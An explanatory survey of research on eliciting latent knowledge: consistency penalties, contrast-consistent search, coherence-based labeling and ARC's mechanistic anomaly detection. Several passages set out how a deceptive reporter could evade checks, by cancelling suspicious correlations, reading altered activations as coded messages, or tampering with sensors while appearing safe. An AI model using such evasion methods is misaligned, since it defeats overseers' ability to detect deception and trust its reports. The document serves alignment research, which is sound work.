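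The reasoning is that a reporter that does well in training and then fails is probably doing something like simulating people, so a report of tampering that people would not have suspected is worth taking seriously, even from a single reporter. Only one reporter has to notice a given problem, so developers can try a risky penalty without worrying that it will ruin the others. The approach fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the rest. Christiano and colleagues thought it could plausibly work for straightforward cases of ELK, but would almost certainly fail for models large enough to run optimisation processes of their own.

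## Checking a reporter's answers against each other

If a single answer can't show whether a reporter is a translator or a simulator, a builder can run the same predictor on many inputs and compare the reporter's answers. Suppose two plans involve nearly the same actions and produce nearly the same footage, but people can see the tampering in only one of the videos. A reporter that mentions tampering only where people can see it is probably simulating people, even though each of its answers looks reasonable by itself.

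This kind of check can catch the simulator because it handles each input separately, and nothing ensures that its answers across inputs are consistent. Sam Marks's penalty on abrupt changes targeted one kind of inconsistency. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that could cover any pattern people would find strange.

### Questioning the reporter many times

The algorithm starts with a question about the world and a complete list of possible answers, such as "Did anyone tamper with the camera?" with the answers "yes" and "no". It samples many situations, runs the predictor on each, and has the reporter choose the best-fitting answer. It then counts how often the reporter chose each answer and shows the totals to a person, who scores how implausible they are. That score is added to the training loss as a penalty, like the penalties on size and running time.

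The most useful checks would probably concern conditional probabilities. People know, for example, that a block in one place will usually still be there a moment later, so training should penalize a reporter if its answers often imply that blocks jump about. Random questions would rarely expose an inconsistency, so Christiano and colleagues suggest searching for the questions most likely to do so. They leave open how to allow for people's own mistakes without making the checks so lenient that every reporter passes.

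"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares checking a reporter's answers against each other to a result in complexity theory about a verifier with little computing power who questions a very powerful prover. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply to each question, given everything asked so far, using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The verifier therefore can't establish any claim that would take more memory than that to check. Two provers who can't communicate find it much harder to lie, because neither knows what the other has been asked. They need a false story that stays consistent under every combination of questions, and in general they can't find one even in exponential time. The verifier can therefore establish many more claims by questioning both.

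A reporter under a consistency penalty is in a similar position to these provers. When it answers about one input, it has no information about which other inputs the penalty will compare with that one, and the number of possible combinations is exponentially large. Answering truthfully might then take less computation than any other way of staying consistent. If so, the penalty on running time would become useful again, after being undermined by a lack of training cases that were hard enough for a simulator.

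### A correlation that gives the simulator away

Christiano and colleagues worked through one such check with numbers. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops the theft. Over some range of inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of protecting the diamond and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. (Both chances are unrealistically high for random actions, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

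Some of the plans include an innocuous-looking action, X, such as repeatedly reading one memory location. This can corrupt nearby memory, which is a first step towards corrupting the camera's data. The predictor has learned this, so when a plan includes X, it puts the probability of tampering at 49%. People can notice X but don't know what it does, so they leave the probability of tampering at 1%. The predictor and people both put the probability that the vault really protects the diamond at 1%, and both treat protection and tampering as independent.

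The diamond looks safe if either event happens, or both. For plans that include X, the two models therefore give:

```
people:    P(looks safe) = 1 - 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199
predictor: P(looks safe) = 1 - 0.51 × 0.99 = 0.4951
```

Christiano and colleagues round these to 2% and 50%. The translator reports the predictor's own beliefs, so it gives "both" a probability of 0.49 × 0.01, or 0.49%.

The simulator combines the predictor's footage with a person's explanation of it. In the 50.49% of cases where the video shows a theft, it reports neither tampering nor protection. In the other 49.51%, it reports what a person would conclude from seeing the diamond. The person gives seeing the diamond a probability of 0.0199, made up of 0.0099 for tampering alone, 0.0099 for protection alone and 0.0001 for both. Dividing each part by 0.0199 gives the person's probabilities after seeing the diamond, which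 are 49.75% for each event alone and 0.5% for both. Multiplying these by 0.4951 gives the simulator's column in the table.

| What happened, given X | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering only | 48.51% | 24.63% |
| Protection only | 0.51% | 24.63% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Neither | 50.49% | 50.49% |
| Tampering in total | 49.00% | 24.88% |
| Protection in total | 1.00% | 24.88% |
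| "Both" if the events were independent | 0.49% | 6.19% |

The translator reports tampering and protection together exactly as often as expected if the two are independent. The simulator reports each in a quarter of cases but almost never reports both. Nothing in the vault would explain this pattern. It comes from human inference, because a person who has one explanation for the footage doesn't need the other.

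Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for "both" under the simulator, about twice the figure in the table. Their figure appears to be the share among cases where the diamond looks safe, before multiplying by the roughly 50% chance that it does. They include that factor in their 25% for tampering. The correction changes the correlation from −0.31 to −0.32, so their argument still holds.

Suppose people consider the two events independent. If they give the diamond a probability *r* of looking safe and the predictor gives it *q*, the simulator reports "both" *r/q* times as often as independence implies. Here that ratio is 0.0199 / 0.4951, or about one twenty-fifth. If people predicted the footage correctly, the ratio would be one and the simulator would pass the check. If they overestimated how often the diamond looks safe, the correlation would be positive. The penalty therefore has to count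 against correlation in the direction that corresponds to people's error, which can be found by asking the reporter about many random inputs that include X. These inputs also have to include cases where the video shows a theft, because among the safe-looking cases alone, even the translator's answers are negatively correlated.

Real events might not be independent. For example, the vault might have enough resources either to tamper or to defend the diamond, but not both. Christiano and colleagues say that the simulator would show a stronger negative correlation than the translator whenever people underestimate how often the diamond looks safe. This is true with these numbers, since the translator's correlation would be only −0.10 if the events excluded each other, but it isn't true in general. If the predictor gave 49% to each of two mutually exclusive events, while people still thought they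 were independent and gave each 1%, the correlation would be −0.96 for the translator and −0.95 for the simulator. A builder would therefore need some idea of how the events are really related.

### How a bad reporter could pass

To avoid this penalty, a bad reporter has to give answers that look consistent. Christiano and colleagues describe how it might do this, starting with the simulator's probabilities for everything in the human model. The reporter then looks for a fact that is true of the current input, such as X, and for two other events that the simulator's answers would wrongly correlate given that fact. It shifts its probabilities to cancel the correlation without changing its predictions about the footage, and repeats this for as many combinations as the penalty is likely to test.

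In the example, the reporter has to keep "neither" at 50.49% to match the footage. It can do this and make the events independent by reporting tampering with a probability of 28.9%, protection with a probability of 28.9%, and both with a probability of 8.4%. More generally, any probabilities *t* for tampering and *d* for protection will pass if:

```
(1 - t) × (1 - d) = 0.5049
```

The translator's figures, 49% for tampering and 1% for protection, satisfy this equation, but so do the same figures swapped. A reporter that swapped them would report that the vault protected the diamond in nearly half of all cases, when it was really tampering with the camera. People couldn't reject this answer as less plausible than the truth, because they expected 1% for each event.

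This fits a more general argument from Christiano and colleagues, who suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. In practice, people choose between several consistent stories partly by preferring simple explanations that have worked before. A cheating reporter might even look *more* consistent than the translator, since it can add correlations opposite to the ones the penalty detects. Christiano and colleagues would like a penalty that is smallest for the translator, but that seems difficult because people's models contain systematic errors. They had little idea whether this problem was fatal.

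Cheating also takes computation, and penalizing that is more likely to work. Most of the computation involves only the human model, so it is negligible compared with running a large enough predictor. But the reporter also has to learn whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe given X. The obvious way is to run the predictor on several more inputs that include X. If the reporter has to do that for every answer, translating may take less computation than cheating.

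The breaker responds with an intermediate model. Suppose that the human Bayes net has size N, the predictor's has size 10¹² × N, and the intermediate net has size 2N and contains a little more knowledge than people have. Where its answers differ from people's, people are probably wrong, so the reporter can look for people's errors without running the predictor. If running time is proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate net take 1/500,000 as long as a single run of the predictor.

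Besides a large predictor, this requires an intermediate net that correctly models every correlation the penalty is likely to test, including those that depend on how memory becomes corrupted. A builder could try to choose checks that only the full predictor can anticipate. Christiano and colleagues called their argument "very far from watertight" and thought some consistency check might well give translation a large advantage.

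They also considered using consistency to shorten the translator. Suppose the predictor describes the world in terms of quarks. The reporter could store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the Earth's mantle, instead of a full definition. A search would then find a function of the quarks that fits these facts. A few facts may be enough to identify diamonds, and the rest of what people know about them would confirm the result. A simulator needs all of that knowledge from the start, so the translator could be shorter than the simulator.

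The obstacle is that the simulator's idea of a diamond fits the same facts, so the reporter's short description would have to exclude that idea while still including the translator. Training might find such a description, but Christiano and colleagues did not know whether one exists.

### Changing an answer and recomputing the rest

Abram Demski won a prize in the 2022 contest for a check that compares a reporter's answers about the actual world with its answers about an altered one. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski treats semantics, the assignment of meaning, as central to ELK. People often compare beliefs to a map, which needs a scale and a key to relate it to the territory. A reporter acts as the key to the predictor's map, and Demski's proposal tests the reporter by changing that map.

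In the test the Alignment Research Center describes, a person questions the reporter about a situation, then supposes a different answer to one of the questions, as in "What if the thief had taken the diamond?" The training procedure finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer, then recomputes everything that depends on the changed variables. The reporter answers further questions, and the person judges whether the new answers make sense together.

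For a translator, the change might be to the variable for the diamond's location at moment 5. The predictor would then compute a later history in which the diamond stays missing. A simulator bases its answers on the footage, so the smallest change might be to the picture at moment 5. The world that produces the later pictures would be unchanged, so the diamond would be back on its pedestal at moment 6, which a person would find odd.

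Checking a reporter's answers against each other works best if each answer depends on a fixed set of variables, because it is then clear which variables to change. The Alignment Research Center doubts that such a set exists in general, because a fact may have no fixed place in the predictor.

If the reporter can read any part of the predictor's computation, the breaker can describe one that passes the test by simulating a person. This reporter always checks one particular part of the computation. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person as usual. If someone has altered it, the reporter reads the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the thief had taken the diamond", and gives the answers a person would give about that imaginary case.

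Writing a short message into the signal can be a much smaller change than moving a diamond in a detailed model of the world, so a search for the smallest change will select the message. The answers that follow will satisfy the person because the reporter bases them on what humans expect. The test fails because the reporter determines what counts as changing an answer. A builder with an independent way to change the diamond's location could avoid this, but would already know where the predictor stores that location.

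### Many reporters

A builder can also train several reporters on different data, or from different random starting points, and compare them. Some contest entries proposed keeping only the reporters that agree with most of the rest. The Alignment Research Center objected that this can help only if some of the reporters are translators, and that producing even one translator would already solve most of the problem. If training tends to produce one kind of simulator, selecting for agreement can also remove the translators. With 95 such simulators and five translators, it would keep the simulators and discard the translators, because only the simulators agree with most of the other reporters.

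ARC's opposite rule, described in the previous section, treats a plan as dangerous if any reporter mentions tampering. With the same hundred reporters, the five translators would be enough to stop the plan. The drawback is that false alarms add up across reporters. If each reporter wrongly reported tampering in 1% of harmless cases, independently of the others, there would be a false alarm in 63% of those cases. Requiring agreement would prevent most of these alarms, but it would also mean ignoring the five translators' warnings. Christiano and colleagues still preferred to have many reporters, and said that without them they would advise a much more conservative approach in practice.

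### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers first tried a consistency check on real language models in a much simpler form. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) started from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and searched a model's activations for something that follows this rule. Their method uses no labeled answers, so human labeling mistakes can't mislead it.

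Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". The model processes both, and the researchers record its activations. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is the last word, so they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true. For each question, the loss is:

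```
loss = [p(yes) - (1 - p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²
```

Here p(yes) is the probe's probability for the text ending in "Yes", and p(no) is its probability for the text ending in "No". The first term is zero when the two add up to one. A probe could make it zero by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The training procedure averages this loss over all the questions.

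The loss is the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout, so telling which is which requires other information. Burns and colleagues reported the higher of the two possible accuracies, though they described a way to decide, in principle, without labels.

The researchers tested the method on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the test datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. The method also stayed accurate when the researchers began the prompt with a series of wrong answers. These badly misled one model, whose direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy. The method's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so in that test at least, it found something other than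 what the model was about to say.

### Other features that satisfy the same loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features of a language model to have the consistency of truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that any yes-or-no property of the questions can have it. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" text a probability of one if the question contains the letter "z" and zero if it doesn't, and give the "No" text the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also proved that for any probe, and any other way of sorting the questions, there is a probe that sorts them that way and has the same loss, if the loss is slightly corrected.

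These theorems don't show that training will find such a probe, or that it could be linear. The result of training depends on which features stand out in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues added a prominent one by ending each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The prompts asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy on the reviews fell to the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the probes had learned to detect the random word perfectly, and which ones did so depended only on their random starting values.

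A more realistic version added the opinion of Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert everybody copies. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. In another test, Alice classified texts by topic and always gave a wrong answer about companies, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt explained this but didn't state her answer to the current question. Nearly half the probes trained by contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. Two simpler methods that don't use labels mostly gave the correct topic.

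This is close to the human simulator. Representing what different people believe helps a model predict text by many people, and a person's beliefs are usually consistent enough to give a low loss. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expected more elaborate consistency checks to have the same problem, even if they avoided features as crude as "Banana". Burns had suggested that there might be only a few truth-like features, so that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, because it would help a model to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

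Farquhar and colleagues' own evidence for a feature that tracks beliefs is weaker than it looks. They point out that in the film-review test, the probe may only have detected whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the text, once as Alice's opinion and once as the answer. The test on companies avoids this problem because it never states Alice's opinion of the text in question.

They also found that the consistency rule contributed little to the results. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations differ most, gave similar answers without using the rule. Subtle changes of wording also affected the results. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Chinchilla's probes did better when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally, although this shouldn't change the model's knowledge.

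*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to fix the method by removing distracting features before training. It sorts the pairs of activations into clusters and subtracts averages within each cluster. If "Banana" and "Shed" prompts form two clusters, this removes the difference between them. It can't easily remove a feature with the same structure as truth, such as what a person believes, without some way to tell which of the two to keep.

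### Labels that predict each other

By 2025, research on elicitation without labels had largely moved from probes to the models' own answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximisation. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels for many statements at once, and gives each set a score:

```
score = α × sum of log P(label | statement, all other labelled statements)
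        - number of contradictory pairs
```

The probabilities come from a pretrained language model, which predicts each statement's label from the other labelled statements. The score is high if the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can recognise. Labelling every statement "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the score subtracts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The constant α balances the two parts.

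Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the method starts by labeling about eight statements at random. It then repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the new labels if the score rises, and occasionally if it falls, which helps the search escape a poor start. Unlike contrast-consistent search, the method can use the meaning of the word "true" to decide which label is which.

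The results were much better than those from 2022. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama models fine-tuned on each kind of label.

| Task | Labels found without supervision | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | 65.5 (ordinary human labels) |
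| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct labels) |

Wen and colleagues also used the method to produce the training signal for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with production-grade human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

The blog-post test is the most relevant to ELK. The five people who tried to guess the bloggers' gender were right only 60% of the time, but the bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could check the answers. The method scored 80%, while a reporter that copied the human guesses would have scored about 60%. So the method recovered something that the model could tell and these people couldn't. But gender, like the capitals and sums in earlier tests, is a familiar human concept.

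Wen and colleagues proposed mutual prediction in answer to Farquhar and colleagues. It adds a constraint, because labels that follow no recognisable rule get a low score. But a rule such as "whatever Alice thinks" or "whatever most people believe" also makes labels easy to predict from each other. The method selects the concept that is most natural to the model for the task, and it fails if people want a different one. When the researchers defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

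*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats debate, repeated self-labelling and the method of Wen and colleagues as ways to raise a model's coherence, meaning the joint likelihood of its behaviours. A more coherent set of behaviours has a shorter description under the pretrained model, so maximising coherence resembles the simplicity penalties in the previous section. The main theorem shows that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model approximates the distribution that generated the data well. This condition may be a problem for ELK because, if people wrote the data, a good approximation includes their mistakes, and the most coherent labels could be the ones people would give.

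### Tests of unsupervised elicitation in 2026

Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods of this kind still work under less convenient conditions. As an earlier section described, an inserted opinion or a political leaning could displace the truth. To keep costs down, the team replaced Wen and colleagues' search with a simpler procedure that repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. Earlier work had found the two about equally accurate, but the team's results apply only indirectly to the original method.

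Some of the tests, in which the task was to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones, used training data where one answer was rare, as it would be for a vault that seldom tampers with its camera. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, every method that relied on them had an AUROC of at most 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. The imbalance didn't affect the probe trained on number comparisons, because it never used these examples.

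Contrast-consistent search should do badly when every claim in the training set is correct. Every text ending in "Yes" is then true and every text ending in "No" is false, so subtracting each group's average should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. On school mathematics, the method did get much worse when every training solution was correct. But it did as well as usual, or better, when every solution was wrong, even though it should have failed for the same reason. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising.

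They also mixed the mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give middling scores to the opinions and confident scores only to the mathematics. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but all of them scored the opinions about as confidently. The mixture was somewhat artificial, and some methods' scores may have reflected the difference between the two kinds of text. Still, such overconfidence would be a problem in a reporter, because people couldn't tell its knowledge from its guesses.

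Combining many predictors helped only a little. In one version, Canavan and colleagues took 128 or 256 directions in the activations and added them to a group one at a time, reversing any that disagreed with the group on more than half the examples. This is a form of the agreement rule from the ELK contest. In the test where political leaning competed with factual accuracy, only ensembles built from principal components gave answers that matched accuracy better than leaning. These ensembles were not reliable across the other tests, and neither was a probe that combined the contrast-consistent loss with labels from an easy task.

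The tests covered only simple forms of consistency, such as agreement between a statement and its negation, so they give no direct evidence about a check like ARC's. That check relies on what people know about how tampering and safety are related.

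## Asking why a reporter's answers are consistent

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were more excited about asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent than about penalising inconsistent ones. They admitted that the idea was vague, and they had no good account of what a reason is or how to use one. It still became ARC's main line of research, and within a year it had led to a method that needs no reporter.

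### Two sources of consistency

People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11. Both reporters' answers will usually fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers fit because the predictor must already contain some structure that makes objects stay where they are, and the translator exposes that structure. The human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story about the footage that meets human expectations.

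Christiano and colleagues thought of a reason for consistency as a way to verify that the reporter's answers fit together. The crudest reason, which they called "just because", is to run the whole computation on many inputs and check. A better reason would refer to particular parts of the computation. If one neuron stands for "diamond in the room at minute 10", another stands for the same thing at minute 11, and a large weight connects them, then the weight explains most of the consistency, though the explanation also needs some facts about how active those neurons usually are.

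Training would then search for a reporter and a reason together, and developers could penalise bad reasons. The simplest penalty would favour short reasons. The translator's consistency should follow from a few local facts, such as the weight between two neurons. The simulator's consistency should need a longer reason, which derives the correlations in the video from the predictor and then shows how human inference turns them into consistent answers. Another option is to favour reasons that depend on facts about the predictor over those that depend on facts about the reporter. This is closer to the original intuition, but Christiano and colleagues did not know how to define it.

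They thought a third approach might be more principled. It tests a hypothesis, H, that the predictor and the person are reasoning about the same reality and that the reporter correctly matches the parts of their models that describe the same things. Finding a reason for consistency changes the odds of H in the usual way:

```
new odds of H = old odds of H × P(reason | H) / P(reason | random reporter)
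```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of H start at one to a million. Someone then finds a chain of facts inside the predictor that matches what people expect. If such a chain would appear half the time under H but for only one in a billion random reporters, the likelihood ratio is 500 million, and the new odds are 500 to one in favour of H.

For the simulator, the reason would include a procedure that searches for values of the human variables that meet people's expectations. That procedure produces consistent answers whether or not the reporter has matched anything correctly, so the ratio is close to one and H remains very unlikely.

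This standard might also be hard to cheat. The bad reporter that shifts its probabilities to cancel suspicious correlations could pass a consistency check, but the reason would be its model of what the check tests. To apply this standard, ARC needed a definition of "reason" that an algorithm could use.

### Heuristic arguments

A proof would be the clearest kind of reason, but nobody expects to prove from a complicated predictor's weights that diamonds stay where they are. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) turned to a weaker kind of argument that mathematicians already use, which treats two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think they are related.

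Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, show how this works. About one in 20.7 numbers near a billion is prime. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one in 429 values of n, so a million numbers in that region would contain about 2,330 pairs. But if n is odd, so is n + 2, and allowing for this doubles the estimate to about 4,660. Accounting for divisibility by three lowers it to about 3,490, and doing the same for other small primes lowers it to about 3,070. Each argument corrects the previous estimate, but none is a proof.

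A *heuristic estimator* would be an algorithm that takes a quantity and a set of such arguments and returns a best guess. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out conditions for a coherent estimator and described a simple candidate that proved inadequate. Their main open problem was to find an estimator that accepts the intuitively valid arguments but not spurious ones.

A commenter on the 2024 overview *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described the core of the idea as a way to say which part of a system one is treating as noise, or which two parts one is treating as independent. The commenter thought this was productive but wanted a lot more empirical work on it.

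### The usual reason for a picture

Christiano described the new method in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Mechanistic anomaly detection finds an explanation for why a model usually produces a certain output, then checks whether that explanation also applies to a new case.

In the diamond example, the method starts from trusted data in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. In these cases, the predictor forecasts that millions of pixels will form the image of a diamond, that the views from different cameras will be consistent, and that the image will barely change over time. An automated search looks for an explanation of this very specific pattern in the predictor's weights. In a predictor that models physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms and reaches the cameras.

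The vault then considers a new plan, and the predicted video again shows the diamond. The table gives some possible causes.

| What the predictor expects to happen | Why the diamond appears on camera | Does the usual explanation apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody disturbs the diamond | Light reflects off the same stable atoms | Yes |
| A robber feeds the cameras a false picture | The cameras no longer record that light | No |
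| A robber swaps in a fake between two frames | The robber built something that reflects light in the same way | No |
| A robber swaps in a copy that is identical down to the atom | The robber recreated the original arrangement | No |

The explanation fails even for the perfect copy. The atoms normally keep their arrangement because everyday disturbances are too small to change it, but the swap is an enormous disturbance that someone designed to leave the arrangement looking the same.

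None of this requires translation. People specify the picture they want explained, and an algorithm finds the explanation, which may be as unreadable as the predictor. They never have to learn which of the predictor's variables stand for the diamond. In the Game of Life example, nobody would have to write the function that identifies which cells make up an object.

In terms of the pointers problem, people refer to the diamond's safety as "whatever normally causes this picture". This gives them an alarm, which is much less informative than a reporter. They can use it to reject a plan, but not to find out where the diamond went.

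The trusted data may contain a little unnoticed tampering, and a full explanation of the data would include it. Christiano proposed setting an upper limit on how much of the pattern bad causes could account for. Suppose that in 90% of trusted cases the diamond appears on camera because nobody tries to steal it, in 9.9% because a lock holds, and in 0.1% because of tampering. Suppose also that the developers are confident bad causes account for at most 0.5%.

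The algorithm may then leave out any causes that add up to 0.5% or less. It raises an alarm if leaving out some permitted set of causes would leave a new case unexplained. A new case of tampering raises the alarm because the algorithm can leave out tampering, while a case where the lock holds passes because it can't leave out the lock. The algorithm must choose among whole mechanisms, since a rule that could sort individual cases arbitrarily would make the test meaningless.

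Some false alarms are unavoidable. If a billion equally common mechanisms kept the diamond in view, each might be rare enough to leave out, and ordinary cases would look suspicious. Christiano thought this could be managed, for example by making the limit small enough.

He also thought anomaly detection was a better subject for experiments than ELK itself, because existing models already posed hard anomaly-detection problems but not hard cases of ELK. For example, when a character in a story written by a language model answers a question wrongly, a good detector should distinguish cases where the model itself can't answer correctly from cases where it represents the character as ignorant.

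*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports experiments on "quirky" language models of the kind Mallen and colleagues built. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The paper concludes that such techniques may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. These results provide little evidence about ARC's own version, which needs explanations that no existing algorithm can find in a large model.

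### Good plans with unusual causes

A detector can also be too sensitive. If the trusted data contain no attempted robberies, a clever new way of stopping a robber is as unfamiliar as tampering, and both will raise the alarm. Christiano considered this much more serious than the other false alarms. Vaniver, a reader of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* on the AI Alignment Forum, thought that wanting to do things for unusual reasons was the typical important case. If so, the method fails where people would most want to rely on a powerful AI.

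Christiano proposed adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted data, the camera and the plate agree because both depend on whether the diamond is safe. The algorithm would look for an explanation of the new case that accounts for each reading separately but for as little of their agreement as possible.

If a clever defence has saved the diamond, any explanation of the two readings has to include the fact that the diamond is safe, which also explains why they agree. If a robber has tampered with both sensors, the algorithm can use the tampering to explain each reading without explaining why they agree, so only this case raises the alarm. Christiano thought this looked plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but ARC put most of the work aside until it knew more about what explanations would look like.

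David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, was more pessimistic. He imagined a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The vault's AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi doubted that any definition would count this as the usual reason the diamond is there and still count tampering as an anomaly. He feared that even an unfamiliar type of drill might set off the alarm. His colleagues expected false alarms only in stranger situations, but without a working algorithm, it was hard to say what they disagreed about.

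By then ARC also had the idea that tampering is fragile. If half of the actions in a tampering plan are removed, one camera may show the diamond while another shows that it is gone. Removing half of an honest plan may let the robber succeed, but all the cameras will then show an empty pedestal. So if a predictor forecasts contradictory pictures for some part of a plan, that would reveal the tampering.

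Matolcsi thought the idea was clever but saw several problems. If an AI hired people to do the tampering, removing some of its own actions might not produce a contradiction. A harmless plan could also fail the test. Suppose a robber is trying to tamper with the cameras and the AI defends all of them. Removing half of the AI's actions would leave half of the cameras undefended, and the pictures would conflict even though the AI had done nothing wrong. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution when he left.

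### Causes that no efficient test can separate

All these proposals assume that an algorithm can distinguish two causes of the same output. Christiano questioned this assumption in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), using an example from number theory.

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random smaller number a, raises it to the power n, and divides the result by n. The number passes if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails within a few tries. But some non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than one of its prime factors, happen to divide 560.

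Suppose people had only the Fermat test and came up with the idea of a prime to explain why some numbers pass it. They then ask an AI for a number that passes the test and has some further property. If that property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the AI may return a Carmichael number. In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to sensors showing smiling people, being prime to there being happy people, and Carmichael numbers to tampering.

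Better tests exist. One checks the intermediate steps of the calculation. With n = 561 and a = 2, 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67, and 67² leaves a remainder of 1. If n is prime, only 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave a remainder of 1, so 561 can't be prime. The example therefore doesn't prove that two causes can be impossible to separate, and Christiano knew of no example that did.

Christiano was worried because there is no obvious way to get from the Fermat test to a better one automatically. People had the Fermat test for centuries before finding, in the 1970s, an efficient test without its false positives. Gradient descent might likewise find a predictor that works in both kinds of case, while no computationally feasible search finds a way to tell the cases apart. He guessed that there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable"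 is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

If it is false, the problem affects more than anomaly detection. A training method for reporters tries to give honest answers the lowest loss, which doesn't help if gradient descent can't learn to produce them. Interpretability has the same problem, since understanding the network can't yield an efficient test that doesn't exist. The predictor would arguably not "know" that it was forecasting tampering, so ARC's rules for ELK might not count the result as a failure. Christiano resisted setting the problem aside on those grounds, because people would still have a competent AI that might disempower them, however one defines knowledge.

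He described some fallbacks. People could make their sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the task, though he disliked depending on defenders always having the advantage. They could also make accidental tampering nearly impossible, then try to show that a system can't tamper on purpose without representing the difference. Or they could find a definition of knowledge under which dangerous systems always know what they are doing, and check that real systems meet it.

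### What should an explanation cover?

Even if different causes are distinguishable, someone has to find the explanations. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) describes this step as the natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plan. ARC expected significant progress over the next six months on the other two parts, which were formalising heuristic arguments and checking whether a particular output occurs because of a given explanation.

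Matolcsi examined the problem of finding explanations in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). Some facts about a model have no explanation inside it. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and anyone explaining the model has to take this as given. But if they may also take as given that the model behaves well when asked to, their explanation can't reveal a model that behaves well only to gain power later. Matolcsi didn't see how to decide which facts may be taken as given.

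He also worried that a search that rewards deeper explanations could waste effort. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them. The search could then use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety. Some explanations will also have to refer to goals, such as "the shop has food because its staff are paid to stock it". If the explanation for the picture of the diamond is that a competent AI has the goal of making the camera show one, it applies equally well whether the AI is honestly guarding the diamond or has stolen it.

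An ARC researcher replied that success on a more limited goal, a framework for heuristic arguments that people can convincingly apply to neural networks, would probably be useful for something. After further discussion, the researcher conceded that realistic uses in alignment can't avoid facts learned from data.

In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder reply. ARC now aims to explain *everything* about a purely computational system and to accept facts without explanation only when they describe the outside world. For example, it would have to explain why a chess program rarely wins after losing its queen, and the explanation would have to estimate the win rate more accurately than playing out many games does. A trillion-parameter network would get a single explanation of about a trillion parameters, built up during training, so nobody would have to choose which behaviours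 to explain.

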